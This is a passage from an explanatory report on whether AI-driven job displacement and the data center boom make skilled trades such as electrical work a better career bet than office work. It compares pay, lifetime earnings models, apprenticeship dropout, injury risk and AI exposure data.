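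Subtracting one number from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The construction figure is an estimate of growth above trend, not a headcount, and covers laborers and supervisors as well as skilled trades. If Goldman's trend reflects construction as a whole, a slump in other building would raise the estimate even if nobody hired another electrician.

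Lichtenberg points out that the work ends when the buildings are finished. Local electricians may still have another project to go to. Morrow told Jean that data center companies in his part of Wyoming stagger their projects so that one starts when another finishes, and he expected to keep about 500 electricians busy for five or six years. That would be long enough to complete an apprenticeship, but much shorter than a career.

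### Whether data centers displace other building

If data centers pull electricians off other projects, the 319,000 overstates how much the boom adds to total demand for trades. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argues that this has partly happened. Spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs. Spending on factories fell 22 percent, and spending on offices and warehouses fell 13 percent each. Wilkins (2026), in *This Graph of Data Center Spending Compared to All Other Construction*, shows similar numbers from Furman's data, with apartment building down 5.6 percent and health care construction down 10.1 percent.

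Furman's explanation is mainly about interest rates. The AI boom added demand to an economy that already had full employment and inflation above the Federal Reserve's target. The Fed responds to such a boom by keeping rates higher than it otherwise would. This makes it more expensive to borrow for a house or a warehouse, so fewer get built. Data centers can also compete directly for workers. Richard Osika, a developer quoted by Osmonbekov, said crews he had been counting on for homes were getting booked by a large data center nearby.

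Goldman's economists also find some crowding out in other construction and in technology budgets, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026).

The economist Alex Tabarrok objects that tariffs, uncertainty and fading subsidies could have depressed other construction even without the data center boom. He was answering Paul Krugman's similar argument about borrowing costs, but the objection applies equally to Furman's figures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026) reports the exchange along with the Census Bureau's spending data.

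The Census figures give some support to Tabarrok. Between August 2025 and August 2026, annualized spending on data center construction rose by about $36 billion, while annualized spending on other private construction fell by about $88 billion. Even if every extra dollar for data centers had displaced a dollar of other building, that would explain less than half of the fall. Some of the rest probably came from factory construction, which federal subsidies had pushed to a record level shortly before.

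Pay at residential contractors rose more slowly than average, which also suggests that demand for new houses was weak. If demand had stayed strong while data centers drew many electricians away from homebuilding, homebuilders would have had to raise pay quickly to keep the rest. Simonson likewise blames the housing slump mostly on mortgage rates and high prices. But an average of 47 percent of homebuilders reported shortages across nine trades in September 2026, up from 42 percent in April 2025, so competition for workers probably plays some part.

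Tradespeople have gained fewer jobs overall than one would expect from the data center numbers. In the year to November 2026, nonresidential specialty contractors added 80,600 jobs while residential contractors cut 27,800, for a net gain of 52,800. The number of newcomers the trades could absorb over the longer run also depends on retirements and training places.

### Comparing one group's best with another's middle

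At the 90th percentile, developers earn $214,670, which is 98 percent more than the $108,510 electricians earn. The median developer earns $135,980, or 115 percent more than the median electrician. Most headlines about six-figure tradespeople compare the top of one pay distribution with the median of another. For these two occupations, that comparison reduces the gap to 25 percent, because it sets unusually well-paid electricians against ordinary developers.

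If $280,000 replaces the electricians' 90th percentile, the comparison reverses, and the electrician appears to earn twice as much as the developer. The fair comparison for that electrician is with roughly the best-paid 1 percent of developers, many of whom earn well above $280,000 once stock is included. About 170,000 developers have salaries above $214,670 before stock or bonuses, while perhaps 10,000 electricians could be making $280,000 with all their overtime and allowances.

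Saleem's article widens the mismatch by comparing the best-paid electricians with computer engineering graduates who can't find work. Computer engineering graduates have an unemployment rate of 7.8 percent, so about 92 percent of those in the labor force have jobs. Electricians at the start of their careers are apprentices, and Caleb Perriton, who runs the trades program at a Wyoming community college, told Jean that $50,000 was a realistic figure for the first year. He said inflated salary claims contribute to high turnover by attracting people without the aptitude for the work.

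In the Charles Koch Foundation interview, Rowe also describes a 28-year-old welder who earned $300,000 a year for three years working underwater in the Gulf of Oman and now has $1 million in the bank. Three years at that rate come to $900,000 before tax and living costs, so either some of the million came from elsewhere or one of the figures is inexact. An income of $300,000 is almost four times the 90th percentile for welders and is very weak evidence about welding as a career. Employers trying to recruit give more modest figures. *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) reports that General Motors' chief executive, Mary Barra, puts technicians' pay at $80,000 to $90,000, or more with longer hours.

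Comparing the top earners in one occupation with the median earner in another can still be reasonable for a particular person. An average programmer with a talent for electrical work might be choosing between middling pay in software and top pay as an electrician. She would need evidence about her own abilities, though, because the wage data don't show how the same person would rank in both jobs.

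Pay in high-wage states can mislead in the same way. The median electrician in Oregon earns more than $90,000, about 50% above the national median. As with plumbers in the District of Columbia, the fair comparison is with local office pay rather than national. Developers in Oregon earn around $135,000, so the gap there is still large, though much narrower than in the country as a whole.

In Oregon, a qualified electrician probably earns more than a typical accountant, since accountants there earn close to their national median of about $83,700. In Arkansas, where electricians earn around $50,000, an accountant who became an electrician would usually take a large pay cut.

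## What pay gaps mean for someone choosing a career

An 18-year-old choosing between an electrical apprenticeship and a degree has to compare earnings over whole careers, because the apprentice earns a wage from the first week, while the student pays tuition and earns little for four years. The student then needs a salary high enough to make up for the late start.

Most electricians train for four or five years and do about 2,000 hours of paid work each year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Fortune (2026) describes an apprentice in Newport News, Virginia, who started at about $42,000 a year, took classes two nights a week and expected to make about $71,000 once he qualified.

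College costs less than its published price suggests. Ma, Warner and Edwards (2026) report in *Trends in College Pricing and Student Aid 2026* that published tuition and fees for in-state students at public four-year universities average $12,290. Grants cover most of that for the average student. According to APLU, an association of public universities, full-time first-year students paid an average of $2,300 after grants in 2025–26, nearly 50 percent less than a decade earlier, adjusted for inflation. Palmer (2026) reports in *Net College Tuition Prices Keep Falling* that the decline has continued. But according to a Brookings analysis, the average is of little use to a student whose family finances aren't average, and a student from a well-off family may pay the full published price.

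### A lifetime comparison

A simple model can combine these figures. It makes the following assumptions:

- Both paths run from age 18 to 65, in today's dollars, with no general growth in pay.
- The apprentice earns $42,000 in the first year and $4,000 more in each of the next four, then the electricians' median of $63,190.
- The student pays $2,300 a year for four years, earns nothing in that time, and from 22 earns the median for the chosen occupation.
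- Both finish their training, and neither is ever out of work.
- Living costs are the same on both paths, and the model ignores taxes.
- Money that comes later counts for less, at 3 percent a year, so $1,000 due in ten years counts as $744.

The value of each path at age 18 is the sum of each year's pay minus that year's tuition, with each year's amount divided by 1.03 once for every year after 18.

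| Path | Value at age 18 | Compared with electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship, then electrician | $1.57 million | – |
| Degree, then software developer | $2.98 million | +$1.41 million |
| Degree, then accountant | $1.83 million | +$0.26 million |
| Degree, then computer user support | $1.35 million | −$0.22 million |

The degree is financially better than the apprenticeship if it leads to a job that pays more than about $71,700 a year. Even a developer who spent her whole career at the 10th percentile of developer pay ($82,460) would finish about $235,000 ahead of the median electrician. Without discounting, the median developer's total earnings pass the electrician's before age 25, and the median accountant's do so at 31.

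The break-even salary rises only to $73,500 for someone who pays the full in-state price, but to $79,400 for someone who pays the average published price of a private college ($46,350 a year). Someone who cares more about money now and discounts future money at 7 percent would need $79,300. Income tax takes a larger share of high salaries, so it would narrow the developer's lead.

The choice of apprenticeship matters most. ClickOnDetroit's *Trade Up* (2025) reports that a five-year union program in Detroit pays $22 an hour at the start and more than $50 by graduation. An electrician who then worked full time at $50 an hour until 65 would be better off than any college graduate with a salary below about $115,000. That group includes the typical accountant but not the typical developer.

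### Debt, early earnings and self-employment

Advocates of the trades usually stress low debt, early earnings and the chance to own a business. Axios' *Gen Z is building an AI-resistant college backup plan* cites a finding by the home repair company Angi that young tradespeople are twice as likely to own a business as people with four-year degrees. It also reports that all 24 graduates of a Philadelphia high school's welding course got jobs paying at least $50,000.

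Jesse Smith, who began as a construction apprentice more than 30 years ago, disputes much of this in *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?* (2026), an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. He points out that most people who recommend the trades have degrees. The older workers he trained under told apprentices to quit construction and go back to school. He argues that a degree still raises earnings, that its real price is low and falling, and that office work is safe.

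Smith is right about tuition. In the model, a student at a public university pays $9,200 over four years, and a median developer earns that in less than a month. Students also borrow for rent and food, and Ma and colleagues put the average yearly budget for in-state students at $32,030 before grants. Most of that budget isn't a cost of choosing college, because an apprentice has to pay for rent and food too.

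The advocates' point about early earnings is stronger. The apprentice earns $192,000 during the student's four years in class, about 20 times the student's net tuition. Smith's essay compares pay and tuition but doesn't count these wages. Counting them doesn't change the ranking of developer and electrician, but it reduces the accountant's lead in the model from about $446,000 to $263,000.

Angi, which makes its money by connecting home repair businesses with customers, says tradespeople are twice as likely to own a business. Even if that is true, most may never own one, and only 7 percent of electricians work for themselves.

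### How much displacement would make the trade the better bet

The lifetime comparison assumes that the office job lasts until 65, but AI puts that in doubt. A short formula shows how insecure the job would have to be for the trade to pay as much.

Let W be the office wage, T the trade wage and F the fallback wage, meaning what a displaced worker can earn in the best job still open to them. If an office worker spends a share p of her working years displaced, her average pay is (1 − p) × W + p × F. Setting that equal to T and solving for p gives the break-even displacement share:

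p = (W − T) / (W − F)

A developer earning the median of $135,980 could lose her occupation for good after six years of a 43-year career, earn the median for all US workers ($50,980) from then on, and still average about as much per working year as an electrician earning the median of $63,190. The share of her career she could spend at the lower wage and still match the electrician is (135,980 − 63,190) / (135,980 − 50,980), or 86 percent.

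A displaced developer might do worse than the typical worker. If her fallback pay were $31,750, the 10th percentile for customer service representatives, p would fall to 70 percent. If she never earned anything again, p would fall to 54 percent.

The formula leaves out the years in college, which matters little for developers but a lot for accountants. Suppose AI either closes the occupation before the student graduates, so that she earns the fallback wage from 22 to 65, or never affects it. The table shows how likely closure would have to be for the degree and the apprenticeship to have the same expected value in the lifetime model, alongside the simple formula's result.

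| Office job | Formula, fallback $50,980 | Lifetime model, fallback $50,980 | Formula, fallback $31,750 | Lifetime model, fallback $31,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 86% | 76% | 70% | 62% |
| Accountant | 63% | 37% | 39% | 23% |
| Computer user support | Trade already ahead | Trade already ahead | Trade already ahead | Trade already ahead |

For computer user support, the formula gives −12 percent with the higher fallback wage. A negative share means the trade pays more even if AI never displaces anyone. But the gap in annual pay is only $1,330, so someone who prefers support work gives up little if she can get the job without spending four years on a degree.

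An 18-year-old who expects to become a developer would therefore have to be very pessimistic about software to choose electrical work for the money, while one who expects to become an accountant would have to be only moderately pessimistic about accounting. This difference is a reason to take the advocates seriously about ordinary office careers, even though most of their examples involve coders.

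An 18-year-old who enters college in 2027 won't look for a first full-time job until 2031. If employers have stopped hiring junior developers by then, she won't get even six good years. But a graduate who finds no work at 22 can still start an apprenticeship, and her fallback wage (F) would then be close to the electrician's wage (T). As F approaches T, p approaches 100 percent.

The formula also holds the trade wage fixed, although office workers moving into the trades or robots on building sites could push it down. It compares only averages, but someone with no savings, or with children to support, might reasonably choose a steady $63,190 over a riskier career with higher average pay.

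### Whether the same person would earn both medians

W and T should be what the same person would earn in each job, but the published medians describe two different groups of people. Economists call this problem selection. People tend to go into work they are good at, so the typical developer or electrician would probably be below average at the other's job. Each median then overstates what people from the other occupation would earn if they had chosen it.

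Differences in individual ability can reverse the comparison. Someone who would earn $82,460 as a weak developer and $108,510 as an excellent electrician would make $26,050 more each year in the trade, even if automation displaced no developers. An 18-year-old rarely knows where she would fall in either pay distribution, but she would learn more about this from her mathematics grades and a summer on a building site than from the medians.

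Selection also affects the usual evidence on the value of a degree. Graduates earn more than non-graduates partly because they already had better grades and richer parents. The most convincing studies avoid this problem by comparing students just above and just below an admission cutoff, who are nearly identical in other ways. The economist Seth Zimmerman did this in 2014 for a large public university in Florida. Eight to fourteen years after high school, students who had barely qualified for admission earned 22 percent more than those who had barely missed.

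Smith refers to such research when he writes that degrees often add hundreds of thousands of dollars over a career. But the students who missed the cutoff in Florida went to community colleges or into various jobs, and few of them would have become electricians. The median electrician earns 24 percent more than the median US worker, so a 22 percent gain over an average alternative could be worth no more than a completed apprenticeship. For a student with weak grades, the studies support going to college over having no plan, but they don't show whether college is a better choice than a good trade.

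A student's major can matter more than whether they go to college. Zachary Bleemer and Aashish Mehta studied a California university that let students major in economics only if their grades in introductory courses met a threshold. Early in their careers, students who just met it earned about $22,000 (46 percent) more a year than they would have with their second-choice majors. Smith gives social work as an example of a major that pays poorly and often leads to a graduate degree that pays little more.

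### Starting and finishing

Smith adds that most of the gain depends on completing the degree. Nearly three in ten students at public four-year universities had no degree after six years, according to Michigan Public (2023), and nearly one in five at private ones. Ben Ost, Weixiang Pan and Douglas Webber estimated the cost of leaving by studying Ohio universities that dismissed students whose grades fell below an exact cutoff. Dismissed students earned more at first because they were working instead of studying. Within eight years, students just above the cutoff had recovered the cost of staying, with a return of about 4 percent a year.

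Apprentices drop out more often than students do. Social Finance, a nonprofit, calculates that 46.8 percent of people who started a registered apprenticeship in any field in 2017 finished it within six years.

Researchers often cite an apprenticeship completion rate of about 25 percent for construction trades, which is misleadingly low. *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States*, by Srikanth, Baker and colleagues, followed 335,212 apprentices who started between 2013 and 2023. Among electricians, 24.9 percent had completed, 36.5 percent had dropped out and 38.4 percent were still training when the data ended. Many of those still training had started only recently and would go on to finish. The Office of Apprenticeship's *Registered Apprenticeship Program Completion Rates* (2026) avoids this problem by defining the rate as the share of a cohort that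 earns a certificate.

The yearly dropout rates allow a better estimate. Across all construction trades, 20.3 percent of apprentices left in the first year, followed by 13.5, 9.8, 8.4 and 5.5 percent of those remaining in each of the next four years. At those rates, an apprentice has a 54 percent chance of lasting five years. Electricians do better than most trades, and roofers do much worse, with 58.5 percent having already dropped out. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Apprenticeship Cancellation Rates By Committee* (2026) is consistent with this, showing that 37 percent of the construction apprentices who started in 2020 had left by January 2026.

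Union programs keep more of their apprentices. Srikanth and colleagues found that the odds of dropping out were 77 percent higher in nonunion programs, after adjusting for trade, region and personal characteristics. Union programs may pick stronger applicants, which could explain part of the difference. Most entrants can't count on a union place. Sherwood, testifying to Congress for an association of nonunion firms, said such firms employ nearly three-quarters of the electrical contracting workforce.

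Even in the main training system for unionized electricians, 32 percent of apprentices don't finish. *Inside Wireman Apprentice Retention Study* (Rege, Vestal and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,011 current apprentices and 149 people who had left. More than 40 percent of the current apprentices reported low wages, high start-up costs such as tools, and little or no savings. Those who had left named low pay as the main reason, but so few answered that they may not be typical. Most apprentices had understood the pay scale before they joined, but 41 percent hadn't known that the work can come and go with the economy.

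In the same survey, 63 percent of current apprentices were 25 or older, which suggests that many did not start at 18. Someone who spends seven years in low-paid work before getting an apprenticeship has a much smaller head start over a graduate than the lifetime model assumes.

The model can account for apprentices and students who drop out. Suppose 60 percent of electrical apprentices and 70 percent of students finish, and the rest leave after two years and earn $50,980 a year from then on. The future accountant's expected lead over the future electrician then shrinks from about $263,000 to $183,000. More students than apprentices finish, but an apprentice who quits has already earned two years' wages.

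### Injury, worn joints and idle months

Annual pay figures also leave out injuries and physical strain. Smith broke both heels in a construction accident at 20, and surgeons rebuilt the right one with bone from his hip. Electricians risk shocks, burns and falls, and according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they may have to move components weighing up to 50 pounds and kneel for long periods.

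In 2023, 12.9 of every 100,000 full-time workers in construction and extraction died from injuries at work, compared with 3.5 for all workers and well under 1 in typical office jobs. Over a 42-year career, the construction rate amounts to a roughly 1 in 180 risk of dying on the job. The danger varies widely among trades. About 52 roofers per 100,000 died that year, mostly from falls, and Smith also names ironworking, power-line work and tree surgery as dangerous jobs.

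One way to compare this risk with pay is to use the value of about $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation puts on preventing a death when it assesses safety rules. At that value, 12 extra deaths per 100,000 workers are equivalent to a pay cut of about $1,600 a year. That is much smaller than the pay gap between electricians and accountants, though an average is a poor measure of a particular family's loss.

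Physical wear probably reduces the value of a trade career more than fatal accidents do, because it affects far more people and can end a career early. If an electrician had to stop at 55 and earned nothing afterwards, the value of the trade path would fall by about $186,000. The break-even graduate salary would drop from $71,700 to about $63,300, almost exactly the electrician's own wage, so losing the last ten years of work would cancel the whole benefit of starting to earn at 18. Many electricians work into their sixties, and others move into estimating, inspection or supervision, so this case is worse than typical. Office workers develop health problems too, but an injury such as a damaged knee seldom stops them from doing their jobs.

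Work in the trades also becomes scarce in recessions. After the housing bust, unemployment among construction workers averaged about 20 percent in 2010 and passed 27 percent that February. For people in computer and mathematical occupations, it was about 5 percent. The electricians' median pay of $63,190 doesn't account for this time out of work.

The break-even formula can include idle time. If electricians went without pay for 10 percent of their careers, T would fall to about $56,900, and the break-even displacement share for accountants would rise from 63 to 82 percent. Five hours of overtime a week at time and a half would more than offset that loss, adding nearly $12,000 a year.

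### The housing boom of the 2000s

Construction booms have changed young people's choices before. *Housing Booms and Busts, Labor Market Opportunities, and College Attendance* (Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, 2018) examines how the US housing boom of 2000–2006 affected college enrollment.

In one model, an 18-year-old weighs the extra pay that college would bring later against tuition, the effort of studying and the wages she could earn right away. A boom raises those immediate wages, which sways someone for whom a two-year degree was only just worthwhile, but not someone who stands to gain a lot from a bachelor's degree. The model therefore predicts that a boom will reduce enrollment at two-year colleges and leave four-year colleges mostly unaffected.

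To test this, they compared 275 metropolitan areas, measuring each local boom by the growth in house prices plus the growth in building permits. A simple comparison could mislead because something else, such as a new industry, might affect both a city's housing market and its college enrollment. So they also ran the comparison using only the part of each boom that came from a sudden break in the trend of local house prices. Population and incomes usually change gradually, so a sharp jump in prices more likely came from speculation.

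Jobs and wages for young people without college improved more where the boom was bigger. Young men gained mainly in construction and young women in finance, insurance and real estate. The share of young adults with any college education grew more slowly in those places, and so did enrollment at two-year colleges. The boom had no detectable effect on bachelor's degrees, as the model predicted.

The effect on attendance was modest but lasting. People born in 1983 were about 2 percentage points less likely to have attended college if they lived in the third of areas with the fastest-rising prices. The gap appeared only among people young enough to have been deciding about college when the boom began, which suggests the boom played a part, though the raw gap could have other causes. Charles and colleagues estimate that the boom explains about a quarter of the slowdown in US college attendance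 in that period. After the bust, enrollment among new school-leavers in these areas returned to normal rates, but most of those who had skipped college during the boom never enrolled.

The study measures schooling, so it doesn't show whether people who chose work over college regretted it. Some earned good money for several years and gave up a two-year degree that might have added little to their pay. But many probably lost construction jobs at an age when rent and children make it harder to return to school.

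Like the housing boom, the data center boom raises pay for manual work quickly, in certain places and for a limited time. It is smaller, though. Construction employment grew by about 900,000 between 2000 and 2006, while Goldman Sachs attributes 319,000 jobs above trend to data centers. Homebuilding is weak now, and data centers have created no equivalent of the real estate jobs that drew young women away from college.

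Today's recruits are also more likely than those in the housing boom to be training for a credential. Enrollment in trade-focused two-year college programs has risen almost 20 percent since 2020, according to Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025), though part of that rise is probably a recovery from the pandemic. During the housing boom, two-year enrollment grew more slowly where building was strongest. When a data center is finished, a licensed electrician can move to hospitals, factories or the power grid, while a laborer hired only for that project has far fewer qualifications to offer another employer.

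The value of the education they give up may also have changed. Charles and colleagues found that the housing boom had little or no effect on how much more graduates could expect to earn later, so young people who skipped college gave up a degree that kept its value. If AI permanently lowers graduate pay, those who skip college now would give up less future income. Trade pay could also change. Someone who starts a five-year apprenticeship in 2027 will qualify in 2032, when the data center premium may be gone, so the ordinary electrician's wage is a better basis for her decision.

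## Which office workers are exposed to AI, and what they earn

An occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. An office worker's risk of losing her job to AI depends partly on exposure, but exposure alone does not predict job loss. An accountant who can write her reports in half the time with AI may lose her job, or she may take on twice as many clients.

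Researchers measure exposure either by rating what AI could do or by recording what people use it for. Both methods start from O*NET's lists of the tasks in about 800 occupations.

The best-known ratings, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, measure exposure to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

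Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tracks how people use Claude by sorting their conversations by task. In March 2026 it published a study that combines both kinds of evidence in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. It counts fully if Claude does it alone and half if Claude helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

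Suppose a customer service representative divides her time among four tasks, with these made-up ratings and patterns of use:

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Adds to rated exposure | Use of Claude | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 60% | 1 | 60 points | Does it alone | 60 points |
| Updating customer records | 20% | 0.5 | 10 points | Helps a person | 10 points |
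| Working out refunds | 10% | 1 | 10 points | Too little to count | 0 |
| Inspecting returned goods | 10% | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Total | 100% | – | 80% | – | 70% |

The two scores differ because AI could work out refunds, but employers in this example still leave them to people. In Anthropic's study, customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, between computer programmers at 75 percent and data entry keyers at 67 percent.

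The two scores are much further apart for many office jobs. Language models could handle 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 percent, according to *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026).

Both scores probably understate what AI can do now, because the ratings reflect the models of early 2023 and the usage data leave out people who use other companies' AI. The ranking also depends on the method. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026), a presentation to California legislators, includes a list based on task ratings in which mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders are among the most exposed workers.

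### The most exposed workers in Anthropic's study

Anthropic's researchers compared the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30 percent who had none, using survey data from the three months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The most exposed workers earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. The share of women was also 16 percentage points higher among the most exposed workers.

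The unexposed group includes cooks, bartenders, dishwashers and lifeguards, most of whom earn far less than electricians, so the 47 percent does not measure the pay gap between office work and the skilled trades.

Exposed workers' pay also varies widely around the average. Two of the three most exposed occupations are customer service and data entry, which pay less than the main trades. Angelo mentions neither in summing up the exposed workers as "the lawyer, the financial analyst, the software developer."

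### Two pay groups

The table lists some large or highly exposed office occupations in order of pay, with electricians for comparison.

| Occupation | Jobs | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.9 million | about $151,000 (2024) |
| Software developers | 1.7 million | $135,980 |
| Software testers | 0.2 million | $104,300 |
| Financial analysts | 0.4 million | about $102,000 (2024) |
| Computer programmers | 0.1 million | $100,390 |
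| *Electricians* | *0.8 million* | *$63,190* |
| Computer user support specialists | 0.7 million | $61,860 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.5 million | about $49,000 (2024) |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | $45,010 |
| Customer service representatives | 2.7 million | $44,770 |
| Receptionists | 1.0 million | $38,010 |

About 3.3 million people work in the five occupations that pay more than electrical work, and about 8.4 million in the five that pay less. No occupation in the table has median pay between $63,190 and $100,000, although some exposed jobs outside the table, such as accounting, do.

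Averaging the pay of developers and customer service representatives gives a figure that represents neither group. Weighted by headcount, their medians average about $80,300, but at least nine in ten developers earn more than this and at least nine in ten representatives earn far less. The average therefore misleadingly suggests that a typical exposed worker would lose a fifth of her pay by becoming an electrician.

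So the second premise, that displaced workers would gain from moving, is plausible for most of the people in this table. Many of those who could gain are women, but women hold only 14.4 percent of construction industry jobs, including office jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

Lawyers may not be among the most exposed workers. AI still cannot do some of their tasks, such as representing clients in court. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists lawyers among the jobs that people can do remotely but that have relatively low exposure. Its more exposed jobs include office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists.

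### Fewer openings for young workers

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from the same study, which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by task rating and compared employment by age.

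Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed groups was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

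The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring; they left or lost exposed jobs less often than before. Most of the people affected so far are therefore starting their careers and choosing what to train for. They have more in common with the teenagers Rowe wants to recruit than with a laid-off executive of 46.

Experience may protect clerical workers less than it protects graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30.

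The kind of AI use also seems to matter. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but didn't fall in the same way where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. High interest rates and remote work can't easily explain this difference, which strengthens the case that AI caused part of the decline.

It is uncertain how much of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is due to AI. The gap shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is good at what colleges teach, so adjusting for education could remove some of AI's real effect.

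Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. They have fallen 30 points relative to other occupations since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed that boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national census survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the gap, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain most of it.

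Anthropic's researchers found a similar but weaker pattern in another government survey. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. They found no decline for older workers.

### Falling employment in the information sector

The information sector lost 342,000 jobs, or 11 percent, between its peak in November 2022 and April 2026, according to the Department of Labor (2026). It lost another 21,000 in August, 11,000 in September and 1,000 in October. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports little or no change in any major industry in November.

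The sector peaked in the month ChatGPT was released, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' breakdown by industry makes AI a less obvious cause of the decline than the timing suggests.

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sector | 2,853,000 | 2,734,000 | −4.2% |
| – Telecommunications | 594,100 | 559,100 | −5.9% |
| – Computing infrastructure and data processing | 480,700 | 454,800 | −5.4% |
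| – Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6% |
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Business support, including call centers | 643,400 | 622,100 | −3.3% |
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
| All nonfarm jobs | 158,408,000 | 159,293,000 | +0.6% |

Telecommunications, film and broadcasting account for 59 percent of the information sector's job losses over the year. Telecom employment has been shrinking for two decades, and broadcasters began losing viewers to streaming long before ChatGPT. AI could have added to the losses, but these figures don't separate its effect from the older decline.

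Computer systems design employs about three times as many developers as software publishers do, and it shrank by only 1.1 percent. Business support shrank three times as fast. If AI caused both declines, it has so far eliminated a larger share of jobs in the lower-paid group than among developers.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That is about 0.3 percent of the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman used its own model to estimate a higher net drag from AI, about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, according to Lichtenberg.

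Counts of this kind depend heavily on a few large announcements and on the reasons companies choose to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, a record, but only 1,265 in October, although AI had not become less capable in those five months. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Angelo reports that critics suspected the payments company Block of doing this when it cut nearly half its staff.

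Goldman's economists see AI's effects mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In their August research, they called the impact "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers." Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that by late October a Goldman memo also described effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services.

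### Low unemployment

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, which rules out mass displacement so far. But displacement on the present scale would be hard to detect in that rate, because the 208,000 people in Goldman's count would add only about 0.1 percentage points to it even if all of them were still looking for work.

The unemployment rate fell in November partly because people left the labor force, about 178,000 of them according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, and neither does a former analyst who now works in a shop.

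In a more targeted test, Anthropic's researchers compared unemployment among the most exposed workers with unemployment among those with no exposure. The gap had grown only slightly since ChatGPT's release, and the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, so it would have picked up what the researchers call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," in which unemployment among the most exposed doubles from 3 to 6 percent.

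Office workers are still less likely to be unemployed than construction workers. In October 2026 the unemployment rate was 2.2 percent in professional occupations, 3.7 percent in office and administrative support, and 4.0 percent in construction and extraction, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rate was 6.4 percent among people whose last job was in the information sector.

A recession could change this quickly. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do this again, unemployment during an investment boom will understate how many jobs AI has already made unnecessary.

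### The official projection for developers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs for software developers and testers will grow 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 1.91 million to 2.09 million, while total US employment grows 3 percent. It expects demand for software in AI, robotics, connected devices and security to create the extra jobs.

For this to happen, demand has to grow faster than output per developer. If AI doubled each developer's output, customers would have to want 2.2 times as much software for employment to rise 10 percent. That is possible, because cheaper software has often led people to use far more of it. But the projection would be badly wrong if output per developer grew fivefold and demand only doubled.

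The projection includes about 106,100 openings a year, but only about 18,500 of them are new jobs. The rest arise when people retire or change occupation, and employers could leave many of those posts empty if AI took over the work. The projection also doesn't show how many openings will go to beginners, who have had the most trouble getting hired.

The outlook is worse for the lower-paid group. In its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau expected customer service jobs to shrink by about 5 percent. Across all occupations, though, projected growth is only slightly related to exposure. Anthropic's researchers found that projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure.

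### How automation can raise or lower pay

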